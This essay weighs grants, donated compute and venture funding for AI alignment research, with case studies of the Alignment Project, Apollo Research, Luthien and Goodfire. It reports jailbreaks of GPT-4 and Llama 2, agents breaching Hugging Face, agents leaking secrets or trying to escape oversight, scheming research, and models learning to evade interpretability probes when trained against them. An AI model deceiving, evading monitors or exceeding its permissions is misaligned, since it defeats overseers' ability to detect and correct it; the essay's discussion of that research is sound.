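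Theory does sometimes become valuable later. Cryptography once looked abstract and now protects online payments, but researchers published many of its basic ideas before there was much of a market. The founders of a second new nonprofit, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), include cryptographers who hope to repeat that success in AI safety. RESI's *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence* counts proofs of impossibility as progress because they can show that a problem needs to be reformulated.

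Publishing negative results can lose a company customers even when its product sells well, whereas a grant-funded group has no sales to lose. Suppose a start-up sells a tool that reads a model's internal activity to tell whether the model is lying, and its researchers discover that models can learn to evade the tool. Publishing the discovery would help every developer that relies on similar tools, but it might also drive away customers just before the start-up needs to raise money. The start-up might instead fix the fault quietly, which would protect only its own customers.

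A grant-funded group can still lose its renewal, and the person deciding may not see a string of failed ideas as progress. Resolution appears to know this. In August 2026, when it had nearly 30 staff, it advertised for an operations chief in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. The person hired would help work out, among other things, how to "sustain a culture of celebrating negative research results".

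Arguments for slowing AI down are even harder to sell. A company that monitors AI agents earns more as businesses use more agents, and its investors bought their shares expecting that growth. If its researchers concluded that nobody should deploy the next generation of models, they would be arguing against their company's income. Resolution gives "We might need to yell" as one reason for staying outside the frontier companies, since its founders think they can be louder from there if they find only obstacles. That reason doesn't automatically rule out taking money from investors, but investors who also own shares in AI developers, as many technology funds do, could create a similar conflict.

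Grant-funded groups can do work that an AI company might not welcome. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds, investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A supplier that depended on OpenAI's fees would have found it harder to take on that investigation and to convince people of its findings. Partly for this reason, some evaluators limit the money they accept from AI companies.

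### Results that anyone can use

The economic argument for grants appears in *Don't default to nonprofit*, a post that encourages altruistic founders to consider starting companies. It points out that companies get paid only for "excludable goods for users who can pay". A good is excludable if the seller can keep it from people who don't pay, as an airline can with a seat. A published finding is not excludable, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Economists call goods with both properties public goods. Markets supply too few of them because people can benefit without paying.

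Suppose it costs $5 million to develop a reliable test for hidden goals, and the test is worth up to $2 million to each of ten developers. The research would create up to $20 million of benefit, so it is worth doing. If a company develops the test and publishes it, the ten developers can use it for free and the company loses its $5 million. If it keeps the method secret and charges $1.5 million, perhaps six developers will buy. The company makes $4 million in profit, but four developers go without the test and outsiders can't check whether it works. Leaving those four without it is worse than it would be in most markets, because a dangerous model can harm people who have never dealt with its developer. With a $5 million grant, the researchers can publish the method and all ten developers can use it.

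Companies publish some research because it attracts staff and persuades customers that their methods work. They have more reason to publish a striking result than the details that would let a competitor copy the product. Grants don't guarantee openness either. Resolution intends to publish quickly by default, but only after reviewing whether a result could also help people do harm. The public-goods argument also doesn't cover everything that safety companies do. For example, running a monitor on a bank's AI agents is an excludable service, and the bank can pay for it.

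OpenAI made a related argument for paying outside researchers when it gave $7.5 million in February 2026 to the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company said outside researchers could pursue ideas that fit no single developer's plans. The fund supports work in fields as far from AI engineering as economics and cryptography, and OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects the fund chose. If one of the richest developers expects its own research to miss useful ideas, a small supplier that depends on developers' orders will probably miss them too.

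### Slight and massive distortion

The public-goods argument concerns work that companies would leave undone. In *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, Kat Woods makes the broader claim that seeking profit also harms the work companies do take on. She accepts that nonprofits change their plans to please funders, but thinks this distorts their work only slightly, because the funders usually want to improve the world too. At worst, a nonprofit follows its funders' opinion of what will help. A company has to follow its customers, who mostly want something else, so for-profits "massively distort your incentives". Woods advises founders to try a nonprofit first. She would consider a company if the research is expensive and the few funders who could pay for it have declined.

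How much distortion a founder should accept depends on how much larger a company could grow. *Don't default to nonprofit* gives a rough calculation. An American whose top income is taxed at 37% can donate a full dollar of that income to a nonprofit but invest only 63 cents of it in a company, so the nonprofit gets up to 59% more money. But if operating as a company adds a 10% chance of growing tenfold, the expected size is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the original, which is more than the nonprofit's 1.59.

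The calculation assumes that a company's benefit grows in proportion to its size. A company that grew tenfold by serving ordinary businesses might do less for safety with each dollar. If each dollar did half as much good, the expected benefit would fall to 1.4 and the nonprofit would come out ahead. The two are equal when the larger company keeps about 69% of its original benefit per dollar. The odds are invented, but the choice still depends on how far a company drifts from safety work as it grows. The post itself warns that investors may not share the founders' view of revenue as a means to an end.

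Hobbhahn's 2023 comment on *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* describes how a company could drift away from safety without ever deciding to. It might start selling a product only to pay for safety research, then move more of its talent to the product because the company and its research depend on sales. That decision is sensible, and the next one may be too. Hobbhahn thinks the incentives towards profit, such as investors, status and growth, are much more tangible than those towards safety. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he gives the example of a company that builds monitors for ordinary faults, expecting this to teach it to build better monitors for dangerous ones. Critics of for-profit safety work often cite OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later took investors' money.

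Grant-funded groups also make compromises, but they have to justify their work on safety grounds when a grant comes up for renewal, while a company raising its next round has to justify its growth.

Hobbhahn did not conclude that safety companies were a mistake, but he thought founders should be confident that their two goals would stay compatible when things got hard, and should take money only from people who fully accepted the mission. One reply to his 2023 comment was that researchers could obviously do better alignment work if they ignored profit, but most had no other source of money. That reply was strong in 2023 but is weaker now that Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in a year. A researcher whom Coefficient rejects, however, is in much the same position as before.

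A commenter on Hobbhahn's later post thought founders should worry less about drifting from safety work. Successful start-ups often change direction, so a company could build whatever sells, then return to safety a year later with more capital and a large team. This could work if the founders kept control, but the investors and staff who joined in the meantime would have joined for the first product, a problem Hobbhahn had warned about.

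These are all judgements from experience, and people with similar experience disagree. In the comments on *Consider starting a for-profit company instead*, where the examples come from health, one founder expected investors to put harmful pressure on any company big enough to matter, while another participant doubted that this was worse than the pressure nonprofits face.

### Pleasing grantmakers and failing quietly

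Researchers can spend years on work that appeals to grantmakers and helps nobody else. In its AI governance call, Coefficient Giving told applicants that familiarity with the outlook behind its AI grants would probably improve their odds, though it also expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. That gives researchers a reason to describe their work in Coefficient's terms, and over time they may choose work that fits those terms. Woods is probably right that this pulls them less far from safety than customers would, if the grantmaker's view of safety is roughly correct. If that view is wrong, grantees may not say so. *Our Approach to Due Diligence* (2026), a memo from the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, acknowledges that power imbalances can exist between funders and recipients. The risk is greater where one funder pays for most of a field.

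Failure is also easier to miss under grants than in a company that needs sales. A failed research project may end with a paper that few people read, or with a renewed grant. Light supervision, which protects researchers' freedom, adds to the problem, and the grantmakers who might notice a failure have a lot of other work. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and fund dozens or hundreds of people.

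In the comments on *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, Dave Orr told Woods he thought the most common outcome for a new nonprofit was to make no difference to its problem. Woods replied that the most common outcome for an AI safety company was probably worse, slightly increasing the chance of catastrophe, and that doing nothing was better than doing harm. BlueDot Impact, by contrast, puts less weight on avoiding projects that might do harm than on finding some that could do a lot of good, and it sees a real downside to ruling out companies as a class. Woods's argument is persuasive for companies whose products also make AI more capable, but much less so for narrow testing tools, which are unlikely to do much damage even if they fail.

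Orr's other point is harder for supporters of grants to answer. He said that a good test for dangerous autonomy in AI agents achieves nothing if nobody adopts it. A grant can pay for the test but can't make a developer use it, whereas a company that sells tests has to learn how to work with developers. Hobbhahn observes that the most influential organisations in almost any field have been companies or governments, rarely nonprofits.

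Resolution concedes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models. It attributes this partly to scale, because small groups struggle with the necessary engineering, and $160 million should help with that. But money may not be enough to get it access to the strongest models. Resolution expects AI companies to keep some of them from the public for long periods. The companies may be unwilling to share them with outside researchers who lack strong security, and in some cases may not be able to decide alone.

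## The case for combining grants with donated compute

A grant can pay for computing, but that leaves less money for researchers, and no grant can make a company open its closed models. Supporters of combining grants with donated compute would use grants to pay staff and let researchers choose their own questions. They would ask companies to provide computing and model access directly. Nobody would own shares in the research, so a team could still work on theorems or negative results that have no buyer.

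The argument assumes that outside researchers are short of computing, which some people dispute. The American nonprofit Center for AI Safety supports the assumption in *Compute Cluster*, a description of the free machines it provides. It says running large models costs so much that many researchers outside industry can't do advanced safety work.

### How researchers get computing

Most alignment experiments run on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Researchers who can't afford to rent enough of them can look for cloud credits, free tokens, time on a charity's cluster or an award from a public programme. They can also ask a grantmaker for cash to buy computing, which is the natural comparison for donated compute.

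| Support | Who owns the machines | Models researchers can study | When it ends | Can they spend it elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | The cloud provider | Open-weight models and models they train themselves | On a date the provider sets | No |
| Free tokens | The AI company or its cloud supplier | That company's models, mostly through their answers | On a date the company sets | No |
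| Charity's cluster | The charity, or a cloud provider that rents to it | Open-weight models and their own | When the charity's approval lapses | No |
| Public programme | A government, a university or a partner company | Open-weight models and their own, plus closed models if the award includes tokens | When the award ends | No |
| Cash for computing | Whichever supplier they choose | Any model a supplier will sell them access to | When the grant ends | Yes |

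The conditions on cloud credits matter a lot to a small team. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may award researchers fewer credits than they request, and the credits expire a year after researchers add them to an account. Researchers can't sell the credits or transfer them to someone else's account, and AWS bills them for any use beyond the balance. Under the *Amazon Web Services Credits Program for Nonprofits Terms and Conditions*, AWS can cancel a nonprofit's credits at any time.

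AWS re:Post's *Managing AWS Promotional Credits*, a guide for educational organisations, lists two common problems: credits expire before anyone uses them, or they run out before the research is finished. Research doesn't use computing at a steady rate, which helps explain both. A team may spend six months designing an experiment, run it in three weeks and then need to repeat it.

Free tokens cover a different need, which is to let a small team use a model it could not run itself. The AI company runs the model and waives the bill. But the researchers normally see only the model's answers, not its parameters. That is enough to test how a model behaves or to have it grade thousands of transcripts, but not to study its inner workings. The company also sets terms of use, which matter most to researchers studying that company's models.

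### Clusters that charities and governments pay for

The Center for AI Safety, a charity, gives researchers free access to a cluster of 256 GPUs. The GPUs are in Oracle's cloud, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Staff keep copies of popular open-weight models, such as Llama, Mistral and Pythia, on the cluster for all users. Researchers have used the cluster to find an automatic way to bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems. Another group showed that a few hundred dollars of extra training could make Meta's Llama 2 carry out almost any harmful request.

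The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* sets out the conditions for access. Staff must approve each project in advance, and they exclude work that makes AI more capable in general, even if it also makes AI safer. A lead researcher can add four collaborators and gets access for one or two four-month periods, with a progress report due at each of the year's three reviews. There is no limit on GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), but the scheduling software gives lower priority to groups that have already used a lot. Researchers may be unable to reserve any GPUs before major conference deadlines.

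In 2025 the charity was accepting new outside users only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. This rule saves its staff from vetting applicants whom a grantmaker has already examined, and it gives free compute to people who have salaries. But a rejection from that one funder can leave a researcher without either funding or compute.

In March 2022, Open Philanthropy also recommended $1.44 million over three years for Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a computing cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, according to *Hofvarpnir Studios* by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI were to share the machines. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.59 million over three years for the lab, this time as cash for the university to buy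 computing. This raised the lab's yearly budget from about $480,000 to $860,000, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley*.

Cash has practical advantages over a dedicated cluster. A lab with cash can rent newer chips as they appear, change suppliers, and pay for a large run one month and almost nothing the next. It also doesn't have to maintain hardware. When Open Philanthropy gave $1.13 million towards an in-house cluster for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the budget had to cover a part-time system administrator as well as the machines.

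Public programmes are usually open to all AI research, so alignment projects compete with other work in the field. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began leading a two-year pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, involving 12 federal agencies and 27 business, charitable and nonprofit partners. Applicants estimate what resources they need and explain why, and awards can include machine time, cloud credits or credits for using companies' models, according to San Diego State University.

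Researchers can need money even to use free compute. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes a separate cash grant to help researchers make good use of the time the pilot had awarded them on Nvidia's cloud. The UK AI Security Institute has given some alignment researchers time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol.

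### What a gift of credits is worth

Amazon offered the Alignment Project, the institute's pooled fund, up to £5 million in cloud credits, and the fund chose 60 projects in its first round. If the fund split the full amount evenly and a GPU cost £2 an hour, each project would receive about £83,000. That would buy roughly 41,700 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs day and night for about seven months. The full £5 million would buy 2.5 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the Center for AI Safety's 256 GPUs could supply in a year.

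Few teams would run eight GPUs day and night. If a team kept them busy a third of the time, it would use about 23,400 GPU-hours in a year. Under AWS's one-year limit on research credits, the team would lose the remaining 18,300 hours, worth almost £37,000 at the same price.

The gift also costs Amazon less than £83,000 in most cases. Suppose supplying a GPU for an hour costs £1.20, including chips, buildings, electricity and staff, but only 20p if the GPU would otherwise sit idle. The credits would then cost Amazon about £50,000, or as little as £8,300 if they used only idle GPUs. Credits that expire unused cost it almost nothing. The gift costs the full £83,000 only if Amazon has to turn away customers who would have paid £2 an hour, or if the team would otherwise have bought the same hours from Amazon.

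The donation can also win Amazon a customer, and AWS openly describes its promotional credits as "an incentive to use our Services".

Whether credits are better than cash depends on what the team would have bought anyway. If it had budgeted £50,000 of its grant to rent GPUs from another company, the credits let it move that money to salaries. The remaining £33,000 in credits pays for experiments it hadn't thought worth the price. If the team values those experiments at half their cost, the credits are worth about £67,000 to it. Amazon spent £50,000 on them, so they did more good than a cash donation of that amount would have.

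The strongest reason for combining grants with compute credits, instead of replacing one with the other, is that credits don't help every team. A group of economists with no use for GPUs would gain nothing from them, while £50,000 in cash could help the group hire someone. Credits are an efficient gift to teams that do a lot of computing, but they are almost useless without money for the people who run the experiments.

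### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project combined grants, donated compute and venture investment in a single fund. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. It offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, compute credits from Amazon, and investment from private funders for commercial alignment work, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants started at £50,000.

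The project's funding was large for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts it at $20 million, compared with about $12 million that Open Philanthropy had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The $12 million covers a much narrower range of work than Open Philanthropy's $168 million for 2024, which includes security and training programmes.

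Transformer also reported that Anthropic would supply compute alongside Amazon, but the government gave a figure only for Amazon's contribution. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now offers recipients cloud credits and API credits, which pay for using a company's models. Anthropic's share may have been API credits.

By 20 February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million) of the £12 million in new money, which made its donation about a fifth of the enlarged fund. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute, the venture firm Sympatico Ventures and others joined at the same time, but their individual contributions are not public. Two mission-driven investors, Halcyon Futures and Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund, had backed the fund from the start.

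It isn't clear whether the £27 million includes Amazon's credits. CIFAR (2025), the research institute that handles Canada's share, said the fund would provide credits in addition to grants. Even if Amazon gave the full £5 million, the credits would be less than a fifth of the total, so the Alignment Project is mainly a grant programme with some computing attached. At £27 million for 60 projects, the average award would be about £450,000.

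OpenAI's reasons for donating fit that balance of grants and compute. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that frontier companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. It wants outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, including ones that would matter if today's main methods stop working as AI advances. It gave a grant and described compute access as an optional extra for projects. This division of labour is in tension with the usual argument for donated compute, that outsiders should be able to run the large experiments too.

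### How the fund chooses projects

Applicants first submit a short expression of interest. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows 500 words for the research problem, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Reviewers ask whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. An actionable proposal should have tangible outputs, and reviewers consider how the work fits the needs of industry or regulators.

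The institute then gives each shortlisted team a research sponsor, one of its own experts, who spends several weeks helping the team improve its proposal. The sponsor can comment on the full application before the team submits it but can't join the panel that assesses it. This restriction is meant to avoid "advocacy bias", according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The panel makes recommendations, and a selection board makes the final decisions.

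These rules separate the people who help write a proposal from the people who judge it, but they do less to keep donors out of selection. The guidance allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria, and funders can restrict what their money pays for. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million, for example, was only for Canadian research. A company could presumably limit its contribution to one kind of alignment research.

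OpenAI says its grant, which the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy is helping to administer, only paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. The timing makes this easier to believe. Applications closed in September 2025, and the institute had planned to tell applicants the results in November, three months before OpenAI announced its donation. The company could have influenced the first round only by picking among proposals that had already passed review.

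That protection wouldn't apply to a later round. Applicants would know before they chose a topic that OpenAI was paying for part of the fund, and some might avoid proposals they thought OpenAI would dislike, even if OpenAI never saw them. The fund also has advisers with ties to AI companies. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute describes the advisers as guiding the fund's direction and research focus, not as choosing projects.

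UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applications. About 59% of shortlisted teams received funding, but most applicants were judged only on those first 1,200 words.

The winners' computing needs vary widely. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, and they probably need few GPUs. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and they want to try it at a meaningful scale. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system designed to judge how reliable information is and to have as little drive to act as possible.

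An even split of the Amazon credits would therefore make little sense, and the institute says it designs each package case by case. If only 15 of the 60 projects needed GPUs, each could receive about £333,000 in credits. At £2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for 32 GPUs for seven months.

### What the grant pays for

The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. A university can cover salaries in the meantime, but a small nonprofit may need savings or another grant. Recipients own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it. The institute left publication restrictions to be settled case by case, and warned that projects with venture backing might face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information.

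Under the rules, teams can spend a grant on computing during a project, including GPUs rented from any provider. They can't spend it on equipment that would mostly serve later work, such as a cluster that would outlast the grant. That leaves funders such as Open Philanthropy, or governments, to pay for long-lived machines.

### Who took up the credits and investment

There is no public sign that any investor bought shares in a company through the Alignment Project. In August 2025 the institute told applicants that for-profit companies might receive venture funding on standard terms, with investors taking a stake, while nonprofits and universities would typically receive grants. It promised details later. When it announced the first 60 recipients, it called all of them grantees. That day DSIT, the government department that funds the institute, summarized the fund in *OpenAI and Microsoft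 join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which mentioned grants, computing and mentoring but not venture capital.

The institute's website still listed venture capital among the benefits in 2026, so the offer may remain open, and investors may have made private deals. But the lack of announced investments isn't surprising. Ordinary venture funds need companies that could sell for very large sums. The fund invited proposals in fields such as learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and most of the people who applied were probably not trying to start companies.

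The institute also hasn't published how much of the Amazon credit it handed out or how much researchers used. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one of the few finished papers publicly linked to the fund, acknowledges grants from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving but doesn't mention credits. Other teams may have relied heavily on them, so one paper can't settle the matter. Until the institute or Amazon publishes usage figures, "up to £5 million" is only the maximum Amazon offered.

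The second round didn't open as planned. In February 2026 the institute said applications would open that summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* repeated the plan. By August its website said applications were closed and the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. By then Geoffrey Irving and others from its alignment team had left to found Resolution.

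The change exposed a weakness of pooled funds. More than a dozen backers share the cost, but researchers still depend on one organisation to run the competition. The institute recommended that most projects last 6 to 24 months, so the earliest grants may end before another comparable round opens.

### Combining support from separate donors

Researchers can also combine grants and donated compute themselves. Geodesic Research, a nonprofit under the legal umbrella of Meridian Cambridge, is one example. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), its researchers thank Coefficient Giving for supporting Geodesic, the UK AI Security Institute for time on Isambard-AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic for API credits.

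The researchers used the companies' closed models to write synthetic training data and grade results. They say access to Isambard-AI made the work possible. The combined support let a small group do research that a grant for salaries alone might not have covered. The group still depended on individual donors, though, since OpenAI's credits couldn't have replaced the supercomputer if the institute had refused access.

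Some organisations offer several kinds of support through one application. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invited researchers to apply by the end of October 2026 for any combination of grants, compute and office space at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund makes grants of up to £200,000 and can add compute in some cases, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

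A team that collects support from separate donors has to manage several timetables. Its grant might last two years, its cloud credits one year and its place on a shared cluster four months. To avoid losing the credits, it would have to run its large experiments early, before it knew which ones were worth running. It could instead save cash for computing in the second year, but that would leave less for staff from the start.

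A grantmaker can ease this problem by promising extra money for compute without paying it upfront. Coefficient Giving did this on a large scale for Resolution. A smaller version would suit teams that start with donated credits. They would use the credits for early experiments and draw on the promised money only if the results justified a larger experiment after the credits expired.

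## Whether investors change what is researched

Critics of venture funding expect investors to pull alignment companies toward whatever sells. Supporters reply that a company can choose sympathetic investors and write its mission into its legal structure. Several alignment companies have now taken investors' money, so researchers can compare what they studied before and after, and examine who controls their boards and what they publish.

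### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is the best test of whether investors change what is researched, because it operated as a nonprofit for more than two years before raising its first investment round. It started in May 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy and others, under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives grants for projects without their own legal status. Apollo became known for testing whether frontier models scheme, meaning pursue a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate.

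On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation. It explained that demand for its tests was growing faster than a nonprofit could meet, and that it expected frontier AI safety to become a large market (Apollo Research, 2026). It had been telling its philanthropic funders since 2023 that it might make this change.

The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, its first sizeable sale of shares. The other investors included Juniper Ventures, which has also invested in Goodfire, and Geoff Ralston's Safe AI Fund. Apollo didn't publish the amount, but said the round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than it wanted to raise. That let it favour investors who supported its mission, which many start-ups can't do.

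Donors had paid for the research that the new company wanted to use, so Apollo couldn't simply hand it to shareholders. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. The nonprofit is to spend its remaining money on its original purposes, such as by supporting other groups that test AI models. The valuation protects donors from a sale at too low a price, but a one-off payment gives the nonprofit no share of later growth. OpenAI's nonprofit instead kept a stake in its company, and that stake is now worth close to $200 billion.

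Apollo's main safeguard is its board, where the third and sixth seats are reserved for mission directors. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so he held a third of the votes. If the board grows to five seats, he will hold a fifth, and with six seats the two mission directors will together hold a third. They can argue, ask for documents and vote, but they can't win a vote without persuading other directors. Apollo didn't explain in its announcement who can appoint or remove them, which matters as much as the number of seats.

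### What Apollo has studied since

Four months after the conversion, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reported that the "science of scheming" was now Apollo's first research priority and that testing current models for scheming had become its second. The "science of scheming" is the study of whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. Apollo's researchers are studying, for example, whether misalignment gets worse as developers use reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

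Critics of venture funding would not predict this change, since AI companies already pay for tests of their current models, while a theory of how later models might go wrong has no obvious buyer. Apollo also kept a governance team that works on loss of control, AI companies' internal use of their own models, and the automation of AI research. It planned to open an office in Washington in June.

Investors may not be paying for Apollo's work that has no market. Apollo said in January that philanthropy would continue to support its governance work and some of its research, and that it had raised the seed round to build products. If grants pay for the work without a market, Apollo is evidence that a company can combine grants with investment, but not that investors will fund research the company can't sell.

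Investors' money has had a more visible effect on the monitoring team, which builds software to catch coding agents that leak secrets, exceed their instructions or try to escape oversight. Its product, Watcher, blocks or redirects agents as they work and lets security staff examine past failures. The team has a research group and a product group, and it uses customers' reports in its research. Apollo says it will publish its findings so that AI companies can improve their own monitors.

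That arrangement could produce the transfer that Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, hopes for in his case for AGI safety products. It could also let customers, who notice leaks more readily than scheming, set the monitoring agenda. The share of the team's published work that concerns scheming would be a fair measure of which effect is stronger, but it is too early to conclude much from it.

Interpretability has disappeared from Apollo's plans. In January 2025 its staff led a review of open problems in the field (Chughtai, Batson and colleagues, 2025), with co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities. Apollo's May 2026 update lists teams for scheming, monitoring and governance but none for interpretability. Apollo may have closed its interpretability team well before it had any investors, so investment may not explain the change.

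Hobbhahn has also kept making statements that a cautious supplier might avoid. On 30 September 2026 he told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo sells such tools, and his testimony is a good argument for buying better ones, so it is weak evidence of whether Apollo would publish a finding that hurt its own sales.

### Luthien

Luthien is a much smaller organisation that changed its legal form before investors had much chance to influence it. *Luthien*, a page from the University of Washington's innovation office, CoMotion, describes the organisation as a nonprofit that builds open-source tools for AI control, the approach to untrustworthy models that Redwood Research developed.

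Luthien's founders gave two reasons for converting it to a public benefit corporation in 2026. They had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up accelerator that accepts only for-profit companies, and businesses were adopting coding agents quickly. Luthien said that "grant cycles move slower than the market we're trying to shape". It was also still waiting for the US tax authorities to approve its charitable status.

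Luthien's founders might have kept it a nonprofit if they had been able to raise grants as easily as Redwood, which works on the same problem. The accelerator's rule and slow grants did more than any shareholder to turn Luthien from a research project into a company that wants to ship products as soon as possible. The effect on its agenda could be just as large, since a team that has to build a product in a few months has little time for long experiments.

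Luthien followed Apollo's example on governance, but with weaker commitments. Its charter allows for a mission director whom an outside body would elect, but the founders haven't filled the seat or set a deadline to fill it. For now the company relies on the founders' signed pledges and their Class B shares, which carry seven times the usual votes.

Those shares give the founders control for a long time. If they own a fraction *x* of the company and everyone else has ordinary shares, they have 7*x* / (7*x* + 1 − *x*) of the votes. Founders who had sold down to 33% of the company would still have about 78% of the votes, and they would keep a majority until their stake fell to one eighth. This protects the mission as long as the founders believe in it, but if they changed their minds, they could use the same shares to outvote anyone who tried to defend it.

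### Goodfire's funding

Goodfire has had investors from the beginning, so it has no nonprofit period for comparison. It raised $7 million in 2024, when it was already a public benefit corporation, to build tools that let developers "understand, edit, and debug" AI models. In April 2025 it raised $50 million more. Anthropic was among the investors, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the study of models' internals one of the best bets for making them understandable (Silicon Valley Daily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025).

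Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two uses for the company's platform. Scientists can extract new knowledge from specialised models, as Goodfire did when it found a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease in a model trained on biological data. Developers can shape how a model behaves, including during training, where Goodfire was starting to put more effort. The company also promised to keep doing basic research.

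### The dispute over intentional design

Goodfire calls its approach to training "intentional design". When a model learns from an example, training software adjusts its parameters to make the right answer more likely. A single adjustment can teach several things. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gives the example of text in which someone solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. A model that trains on it gets better at maths and also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools divide the adjustment into labelled parts, with the aim of keeping the improvement in maths and removing the pirate talk.

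The company has gone furthest with hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Using statements that another model had checked against the web, its researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is making something up. They then rewarded the model for answers that didn't set off the probe. Hallucinations fell by about half, although McGrath agrees that much of the improvement came from using the probe while the model was answering, to make it stop and check itself.

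The objection is that training a model against a detector may only teach it to evade the detector. Suppose a probe flags 100 false answers before training and ten afterwards. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to produce false answers in a form the probe doesn't detect. A developer with no other detector can't tell which. Many safety researchers, including Amodei, want to reserve interpretability for a final check on finished models. Training on interpretability signals could make that check unreliable, and developers might not notice.

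McGrath calls this "a real tension". He accepts that crude versions of the method fail, and in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained how Goodfire tried to avoid the problem. Its researchers ran the probe on a copy of the model that stayed frozen during training, and the model being trained received only a score for each piece of text. To score well while still making things up, it would have had to find wording that made the frozen copy's internal activity look innocent, which was harder than no longer making things up. The probe still worked on the trained model after billions of tokens of training, and the web-checked answers confirmed that hallucinations had fallen.

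He also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and reserving others for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because developers run them constantly, while a final test can use slower and more thorough methods. He concedes that the idea is still hypothetical, and that it would offer less protection if all the tools shared the same assumptions about how models store information.

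The hallucination result is encouraging but narrow. A model has little to gain from hiding a hallucination, and the researchers could check its facts against the web. They have no similar independent way to check for deception. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said on the podcast that he wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and McGrath said nobody should yet use them in training a frontier model. Research from FAR.AI, which the podcast also discussed, found that models learn to evade detection under some training set-ups.

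Other safety researchers defend the work. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, a February 2026 post by someone who has studied such methods, argues that researchers should test which techniques damage detectors. The author worries most about retraining the probe every few steps, because this pressures the model to evade every possible probe. The author also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as a final check, which would make damage to detectors less of a loss.

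One commenter replied that AI companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already proved it harmful, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Another guessed that rewarding a model for passing one probe might teach it to evade many. Both concerns are plausible, and experiments could settle much of the disagreement. Goodfire doesn't publish all of its methods, which makes such experiments harder.

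### Whether sales drive Goodfire's work

McGrath said on the podcast that Goodfire holds back some results, partly for commercial reasons and partly so that it can retreat from a technique if it turns out to be dangerous. He described the company as "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist". Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind a decision to withhold results.

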